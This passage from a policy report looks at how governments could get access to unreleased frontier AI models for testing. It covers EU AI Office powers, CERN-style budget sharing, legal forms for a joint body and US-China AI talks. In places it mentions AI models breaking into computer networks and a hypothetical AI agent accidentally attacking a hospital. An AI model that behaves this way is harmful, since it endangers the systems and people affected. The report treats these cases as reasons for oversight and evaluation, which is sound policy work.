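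Virkkunen said in October that a company that calls its own system very dangerous should not put it on the market. Anthropic had not put Mythos 5.1 on the European market, so the AI Office probably could not demand access to it. CMS also thought it unclear whether the Act would cover a model that Europeans cannot use but that someone elsewhere uses to hack European systems.

The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, also needed Anthropic's consent. It began testing the older Mythos 5 in September after months of talks with the company, and at that time it still had no access to Mythos 5.1.

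### How the Commission has used its powers

So far the Commission has mainly requested information. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates the first requests to 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. One group of requests dealt with security, outside evaluations and monitoring of models in use. Another went to more than 30 companies that had not published proper summaries of their training data, so the large number often quoted in the press is little evidence of safety enforcement.

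The requests were titled "Simple request for information". For AI systems, a company does not have to answer a simple request, but it can be fined for a misleading reply. If the Commission makes the request by formal decision, it can also fine companies for incomplete answers. In October the Commission sought more information from OpenAI and Anthropic about their models' break-ins, having reportedly found their voluntary statements insufficient. It was not publicly known which form its letters took. By then the Commission had found no breach and imposed no penalty, and it does not seem to have announced an evaluation under Article 92 since.

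That is not a sign of failure after four months, because a regulator normally asks for documents before it examines a product. But nobody yet knows how well the AI Office can test a frontier model or how a developer would respond to a demand for its source code. Martino Lena points out that developers also still largely decide what "safe" means, which test counts as conclusive and when to stop testing, and they do not have to disclose these as decisions. She wants a public classification of such decisions so that the AI Office can question them. Without one, officials might obtain a model and still judge it by the developer's standards.

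### Who would have had Mythos 5.1?

A larger Network would not have gained access to Mythos 5.1 in September 2026. Its secretariat would have been another organisation outside the United States, and its members could not have changed Anthropic's decision by voting. At best, the American centre could have tested the model and shared its findings with the others, if the US government and Anthropic had agreed. Britain could have shared its findings about GPT-6 Astra in the same way, but under the sharing rules Thurnherr proposed, most members would have had to wait until the model was released.

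Australia might strengthen the Network's position. Its parliamentary committee on AI has suggested that developers who train models abroad could meet Australian requirements through the Network. A British or American test would then help a developer enter the Australian market. If Canada, Japan and others adopted the same rule, one test could help a developer enter several markets, which would give companies a commercial reason to cooperate. This would not help with a model that its developer does not offer abroad.

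A European laboratory would have been in much the same position as ENISA, which got an older model after long negotiations. It could have learned little about a specific danger in Mythos 5.1 from its own models. Open-weight models are too far behind for a laboratory that relied on them to warn a hospital about next month's release. The AI Security Institute found that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro matched the hacking skills of closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025.

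Only a merged project of the kind Brundage proposes would have avoided the problem, because it would have included the leading developers. Even then, their governments would have had to let foreign colleagues work on the models, and the US order of June expressly forbade this for two of the models.

An inspection body's right to access unreleased models depends on which states are members. If the United States had ratified a treaty covering models like Mythos 5.1 and written the inspectors' rights into American law, inspectors could have demanded access. The US government could still have refused, as Iran has refused the IAEA, but it would have broken the treaty, and other governments could have responded together. In September it broke no publicly known agreement, because it had only asked companies not to do something voluntary. A body founded by the states that signed the leaders' Call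 would have had no right to demand access, because the United States did not sign.

A treaty could also accommodate the American concern by, for example, giving the developer's home country two weeks to test a model and repair its networks before foreign inspectors arrive. The United States would keep its head start, and other countries would know when they would get access. This seems more realistic than immediate access for all, though the current US administration rejects even loose global rules.

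The promises that governments and companies are now discussing would not guarantee access to unreleased models. In Paris, developers agreed to support independent tests only where appropriate. The planned Manchester Compact would let independent experts assess how well companies manage risks, according to IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'*. A company could satisfy the compact by showing the experts its procedures without giving them an unreleased model.

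### What would settle the point

The next major releases will show whether the October arrangement holds, but a few successes would not prove much. Suppose the White House or a developer still meant to withhold one major model in five. The chance that the British institute would nevertheless receive the next four is

0.8⁴ ≈ 0.41, or 41 per cent.

Twelve models in a row would be much better evidence, since at 80 per cent for each model the chance of such a run is only about 7 per cent (0.8¹² ≈ 0.07). This calculation assumes that each release is a separate decision, but one policy change in Washington could affect them all. Access to a single model like Mythos 5.1, which a company at first limits to American partners, would therefore be more informative than access to several ordinary products. If the institute received such a model before its launch, the voluntary system would look considerably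 stronger.

The institute could publish the date on which it received each model next to the release date, without revealing any test results. Readers of its reports on GPT-6.2 Astra could then better judge whether the developer provided the model early enough for the institute to find and report faults and influence the release.

In Europe, the first evaluation under Article 92 will show what kind of access the AI Office can get and whether it has the staff to use it. If the model is already on sale, the evaluation won't settle whether the Office can get access before release. Settling that would probably take a court ruling on a case in which the Office demands an unreleased model and the developer cites the exclusion for research and testing. EU governments could also change the law. Hungary's plan for EU safety teams inside the leading laboratories would give Europe access during development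 if the American companies and their government allowed it.

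## Cost, membership and legal form

Besides arranging access, governments would have to decide who pays for a common body, who may join and what its legal basis would be. A treaty organisation could give Britain and Switzerland a full vote, but it takes years to found. An EU body could start sooner, but countries outside the EU would have less say in it.

### What the bodies and plans cost

The table gives yearly budgets in euros, converted at 1.14 euros to the pound, 1.05 to the Swiss franc and 0.85 to the US dollar. The IAEA's figures and CERN's staff number are rounded. A dash marks a missing detail.

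| Body or plan | Annual budget, million euros | Staff |
|---|---|---|
| British AI Security Institute | 75 (2025/26) | More than 100 technical staff (June 2026) |
| IAEA | More than 400 (regular budget, 2024) | About 2,500 (2024) |
| CERN | 1,340 (contributions, 2026) | About 2,700 employees (2024) |
| Resident scholars, plan of the Technology Policy Institute | 10 (2026 plan) | About 14 scholars |
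| European Future AI Initiative (EFAI) | 160 in company pledges, plus public computing time (from 2027) | — |
| CERN for AI, plan of the Centre for Future Generations | 10,000–11,700 (first three years, 2025 plan) | — |

The British figure comes from DSIT (2025), which planned £66 million for 2025/26 and £60 million for each of the following four years. If the £120 million the Treasury added in October 2026 covers the same four years, the institute will have £90 million a year, or about €103 million.

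Inspection costs less than people tend to think. The IAEA spends roughly €150 million a year on nuclear safeguards, a little over a third of its regular budget and about twice the British institute's budget. An AI inspectorate would have fewer sites to visit but pay its engineers more.

Building frontier models is expensive mainly because of the computers. Petropoulos and colleagues would spend about €25 billion of their €30–35 billion on data centres, and they put the average life of an AI chip at four years. If chips made up half of the €25 billion, replacing them would cost about €3 billion a year, more than twice CERN's annual budget. A body that only evaluates models would avoid most of this expense.

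### Splitting a bill of €100 million

With €100 million a year, a third more than the British institute cost in 2025/26, a European evaluation body could employ about 130 technical staff if it spent the money in the same way.

Under CERN's rule, members would pay in proportion to their national income. CERN's *Scale of contributions for 2011* based each country's share on its net national income from 2007 to 2009, converted into Swiss francs, so a member's share fell when its currency lost value. CERN's Council revised the arrangements in December 2025, so some details may have changed.

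CERN's scale for 2026 gives Germany 20.44 per cent, France 12.96, Poland 3.31 and Estonia 0.17. If the new body had the same 25 members as CERN, these percentages would also be the contributions in millions of euros. With a smaller group, each country pays more:

contribution = €100 million × (country's percentage / total percentage of the participating countries)

The 20 EU states that belong to CERN account for 75.99 per cent of its scale of contributions, and Germany alone accounts for 20.44 per cent. If only these 20 states shared a €100 million budget in the same proportions, Germany would pay €26.9 million (100 × 20.44 / 75.99).

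| Country | All 25 CERN members, million euros | The 20 EU states in CERN | Those 20 plus Britain and Switzerland |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | 20.4 | 26.9 | 21.6 |
| France | 13.0 | 17.1 | 13.7 |
| Poland | 3.3 | 4.4 | 3.5 |
| Estonia | 0.17 | 0.22 | 0.18 |
| United Kingdom | 15.1 | — | 15.9 |
| Switzerland | 3.8 | — | 4.0 |

Seven EU countries are not full members of CERN: Croatia, Cyprus, Ireland, Latvia, Lithuania, Luxembourg and Malta. If they joined the evaluation body, the other countries would pay slightly less.

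Estonia would get the most for its money. Spent alone, its €220,000 would pay for little more than one employee at the British institute's top ordinary salary, and one person can't test a frontier model. In a common body, the same money would give Estonia a share in the work of 130 people. Germany would pay about 120 times as much, but each country would have one vote if the body also copied CERN's voting rule. Germany and France would together provide 44 per cent of the money and have two of the 20 votes, so they might ask for more votes.

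The sums are small for the large states. Germany's €26.9 million is about a tenth of what it pays CERN, and Britain pays CERN more than two and a half times what it spends on its AI institute. Cost is therefore unlikely to be the main reason if European governments fail to found an evaluation body.

### Five legal forms

The next table compares five ways to organise a common body. The last column shows how long a similar body took to start.

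| Form | Who can join | Who pays | What it may compel | How long a comparable body took |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Informal network | Anyone the members accept | Each member pays for its own office | Nothing | The Network: announced in May 2024, first met in November 2024 |
| Network with a secretariat | Anyone the members accept | The members or a host organisation | Nothing by law, though members can agree to review each other | Financial Stability Board: agreed in April 2009, first met in June 2009 |
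| EDIC | At least three EU states; others if its statutes allow | Its members, possibly with EU grants | Only what its contracts provide | The first EDIC: approved in February 2024, about a year after the legal form became available |
| EU agency | EU states; some neighbours, usually without a vote | The EU budget, sometimes with fees from companies | Whatever EU law allows, including fines | Anti-Money Laundering Authority: proposed in July 2021, opened in July 2025 |
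| Treaty organisation | States that accept the treaty and meet its conditions | Its members, on an agreed scale | Whatever the members have accepted | CERN: June 1950 to September 1954; IAEA: December 1953 to July 1957 |

The Financial Stability Board is a good precedent for a stronger Network. The G20 created it from a looser forum of finance officials during the financial crisis, and both the United States and China belong to it. The Bank for International Settlements in Basel houses and funds its small secretariat. Members review how well the others have carried out common standards but cannot force compliance. The Board operated for almost four years before it became a legal association in January 2013. The Network could likewise appoint a secretariat now and acquire a legal form when it needs to sign contracts. But most AI institutes lack the power over developers that finance ministries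 and central banks have over banks at home, so a review by other members could embarrass a government without changing what a company does.

A European Digital Infrastructure Consortium (EDIC) can own computers and employ testers. Companies and countries outside the EU may take part if the statutes allow, but EU member states must hold a majority of the votes. The form suits a shared testing centre fairly well, but it does not give anyone the right to demand access to an AI model.

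An EU agency could have that right, but setting one up takes longer. The Anti-Money Laundering Authority opened four years after the Commission proposed it and is not due to supervise financial firms directly until 2028. On a similar timetable, an AI agency proposed now would start supervising directly in 2033.

Petropoulos and colleagues prefer a Joint Undertaking, which can accept public and private money and admit countries outside the EU. They note that EuroHPC, which has this form, became operational ten months after it was proposed. However, the Commission ran it for nearly two more years, until it became autonomous in September 2020. By the end of 2023 it had just 36 staff, which it blamed on its small administrative team and a shortage of specialists, according to the EU's auditors, whom Petropoulos and colleagues cite. An AI body would compete for even scarcer experts, so it would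 need freedom to set pay as well as a legal form that can be set up quickly.

The EU could also separate the power to demand access to a model from the work of testing it. The AI Act lets the Commission appoint independent experts to evaluate models on its behalf. The AI Office could require access and then ask testers at an EDIC or a Joint Undertaking to examine the model, if they met the Act's conditions for independence. This would probably be quicker than founding an agency, and the AI Office would not have to hire every specialist itself.

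### What the treaty bodies did while they waited

CERN began with a resolution at a UNESCO conference in June 1950. Eleven states set up a provisional council in February 1952, and the council chose a site near Geneva that October, before governments had signed the Convention. They signed it in July 1953, and it came into force in September 1954. The first accelerator started in 1957.

President Eisenhower proposed the IAEA in his "Atoms for Peace" speech in December 1953. States approved its statute in October 1956, and the agency began in July 1957. It made its first safeguards agreement two years later. If governments proposed a treaty organisation for AI in December 2026 and kept to that schedule, it would open in the summer of 2030 and make its first inspection agreement in about 2032. By then, any capability threshold in the original proposal would be badly out of date.

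Governments could use CERN's provisional council as a model and have a small interim group run tests, train inspectors and draft technical rules during the treaty negotiations. The group would have no right of entry, but its members would learn which powers they needed.

Joining an established treaty body can also be slow. Estonia became an associate member of CERN in 2021, three years after formally applying, and a full member in 2024 (Research Professional News, 2024). For an AI institution, Petropoulos and colleagues propose that an existing member guide each applicant through the process, a method they take from Singapore's Digital Economy Partnership Agreement. Members would still vote on whether to admit the applicant.

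### Britain and Switzerland

Petropoulos and colleagues want Britain, Switzerland and Canada among the founders of their institution. London and Zurich are major centres of AI research. In the €100 million example, Britain and Switzerland would together pay almost €20 million and cut Germany's contribution by more than €5 million.

The European Commission has been less welcoming. In 2025 a spokeswoman said that its plans were "normally" for EU countries and that the comparison with CERN was symbolic, according to Swissinfo's *Switzerland risks exclusion from Europe’s ‘CERN for AI’*. She was referring to a laboratory and computing centres, but an evaluation body could be harder for non-EU countries to join. Andrea Rizzoli, who directs an AI research institute in Lugano, told Swissinfo that the EU already excludes outsiders from some strategic projects, including in cybersecurity. Testing whether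 models can break into computer networks would easily fall into that category.

Association agreements are one way round the problem. Britain takes part in EuroHPC without being an EU member, through its association with Horizon Europe, the EU's research programme. It is also used to paying for European projects. DSIT has set aside £2.1 billion for EU programmes in 2026/27, 35 times the sum it planned for the AI institute that year. But such links can be fragile. Switzerland's talks with the EU on a wider agreement broke down in 2021, and Swiss universities regained access to programmes such as Horizon Europe only in January 2025. A testing body could not work well if a dispute over trade or migration might remove some of its best staff.

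British membership would also give the body access to fewer models than it might seem. The British institute could not simply pass American companies' unreleased models, or the most sensitive results, to twenty other governments, but it could contribute test methods, software and experienced people. Some of this does not require membership, since the British institute and the EU AI Office ran joint cyber security tests in 2025.

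A treaty organisation would solve the voting problem, because Britain and Switzerland could join as equals, as they did at CERN. In the meantime, an EU testing centre could sign a cooperation agreement with the British institute and exchange staff. Both sides would find this less satisfying than joint ownership, but they could do it within months.

### Washington and Beijing

China is a member of the IAEA but not of the Network. In 2026 it began regular talks on AI with the United States. In May, after President Trump's state visit, Beijing confirmed plans for a formal dialogue, according to South China Morning Post's *China and US to hold dialogue on AI governance, Beijing confirms* (2026). The two governments held the first round in September as part of their trade talks, as Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports. He Lifeng, a Chinese vice-premier, and Scott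 Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, led the delegations, according to United Daily News' *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, and neither man runs an office that tests models.

During President Xi's visit to Washington later that month, the two sides agreed to continue the dialogue and to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents (Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026)). They could not agree on a name for the dialogue. The White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026)), while the Chinese version refers to artificial intelligence.

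The US-China AI incident channel has a limited purpose. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that an AI agent breaking into websites in either country would be a likely reason for a warning. Each government would first need to make its own companies report serious incidents, which no US federal law yet requires, and then the two would have to agree on a threshold for alerts. According to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026), public statements as of mid-November still left out who would staff the channel and what would happen after an alert.

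Triolo suggested that existing safety institutions could provide the technical staff. This would give the American centre and its Chinese counterparts a practical reason to work together. It would not be enough by itself. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* (2026) argues that neither government has a body that combines the skill to evaluate models with authority over national security. Testers with no power to disconnect a data centre might therefore understand a warning at once, while the security officials who have that power might not.

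The dialogue may also deal with evaluation. On 10 November Bessent said he expected the two sides to "exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release" (Sputnik, *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue*, 2026). The Network does similar work, and since its manual is public, Chinese testers can already use it. In *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (2026), MacCarthy and Schonander had recommended a modest technical exchange of this kind, excluding export controls, open-source policy and access to American models. They also wanted both delegations to combine senior officials with technical experts, because a 2024 meeting in Geneva had stalled.

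After Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November, Bessent said they had agreed to keep people involved in any major military operation that uses AI (The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that the agreement does not appear in any written statement from the talks. An inspector could hardly check compliance with the agreement when its exact terms have not been published.

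Trump's position is unclear. Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says* reports that he said both leaders wanted regulations, but VOA quotes him opposing "any form of globalist regulation". The governments had scheduled the next round of the dialogue for 27 November and do not seem to have published any results by early December.

There are some grounds for optimism. The two presidents met three times in about six months, and the talks continued after the US Commerce Department announced new limits on China's access to advanced chips, days before Bessent spoke about Shenzhen. The United States and the Soviet Union were both founding members of the IAEA at the height of the Cold War.

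But Quartz (2026) reported in July that Chinese authorities were discussing limits on foreign access to China's most capable models, while the United States was considering limits on American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models. China also proposed a world AI cooperation organisation in 2025, and at a conference in Shanghai in July 2026 it formed AI partnerships with 28 countries, mostly in the Global South, according to Asia Times (2026).

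A body in which American and Chinese officials test each other's unreleased models is therefore not a realistic prospect, but a working incident channel and an exchange of general test methods are realistic. Chris McGuire, a former official of the US National Security Council, thought the September agreement might already be close to the most that relations between the two countries would allow. The G20 could bring both countries into a wider warning system in 2027, but it would have to ask much less of them than an inspectorate would need to.

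### Wide membership or shared secrets

More members would make a body's findings acceptable in more countries, but they would also increase the risk of leaks. If every office again has a 2 per cent chance of a serious leak in a year, the chance of at least one among 25 offices, as many as CERN has members, is

1 − 0.98²⁵ ≈ 0.40, or 40 per cent.

Some messages, however, don't need to contain secrets. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution gave VOA the example of an accidental AI attack that shuts down a hospital. If the agent responsible were running in a Chinese data centre and the hospital were in Ohio, a useful warning would include when the attack began, which network addresses it came from and how to block it. It would not have to include the model's weights, training methods or the prompt that set it off. Governments could send such a warning to every country without giving away much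 of commercial or military value.

Only a small group with good security and close relations should hold working jailbreaks and private test tasks. Membership could therefore be nearly universal for incident warnings, broad for test methods and narrow for the details of dangerous results.

Petropoulos and colleagues propose something similar for their laboratory. Full members would pay more, vote and have access to the most sensitive work, while partial members would take part in basic research and other less secret projects. Even a company from a full member country could lose access if it had worrying ties to a government the members distrusted. The members could suspend a state's vote, restrict its access or expel it if, for example, it passed on technology without permission.

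This protects secrets, but countries in the outer group would have to accept results they could not check. If the inner group told Kenya that a new model was safe to use in Kenyan banks, Kenyan officials would want to know whether the testers had missed something. If a second full member repeated the test, Kenya would have two independent opinions, and neither institute would have to reveal its test tasks.
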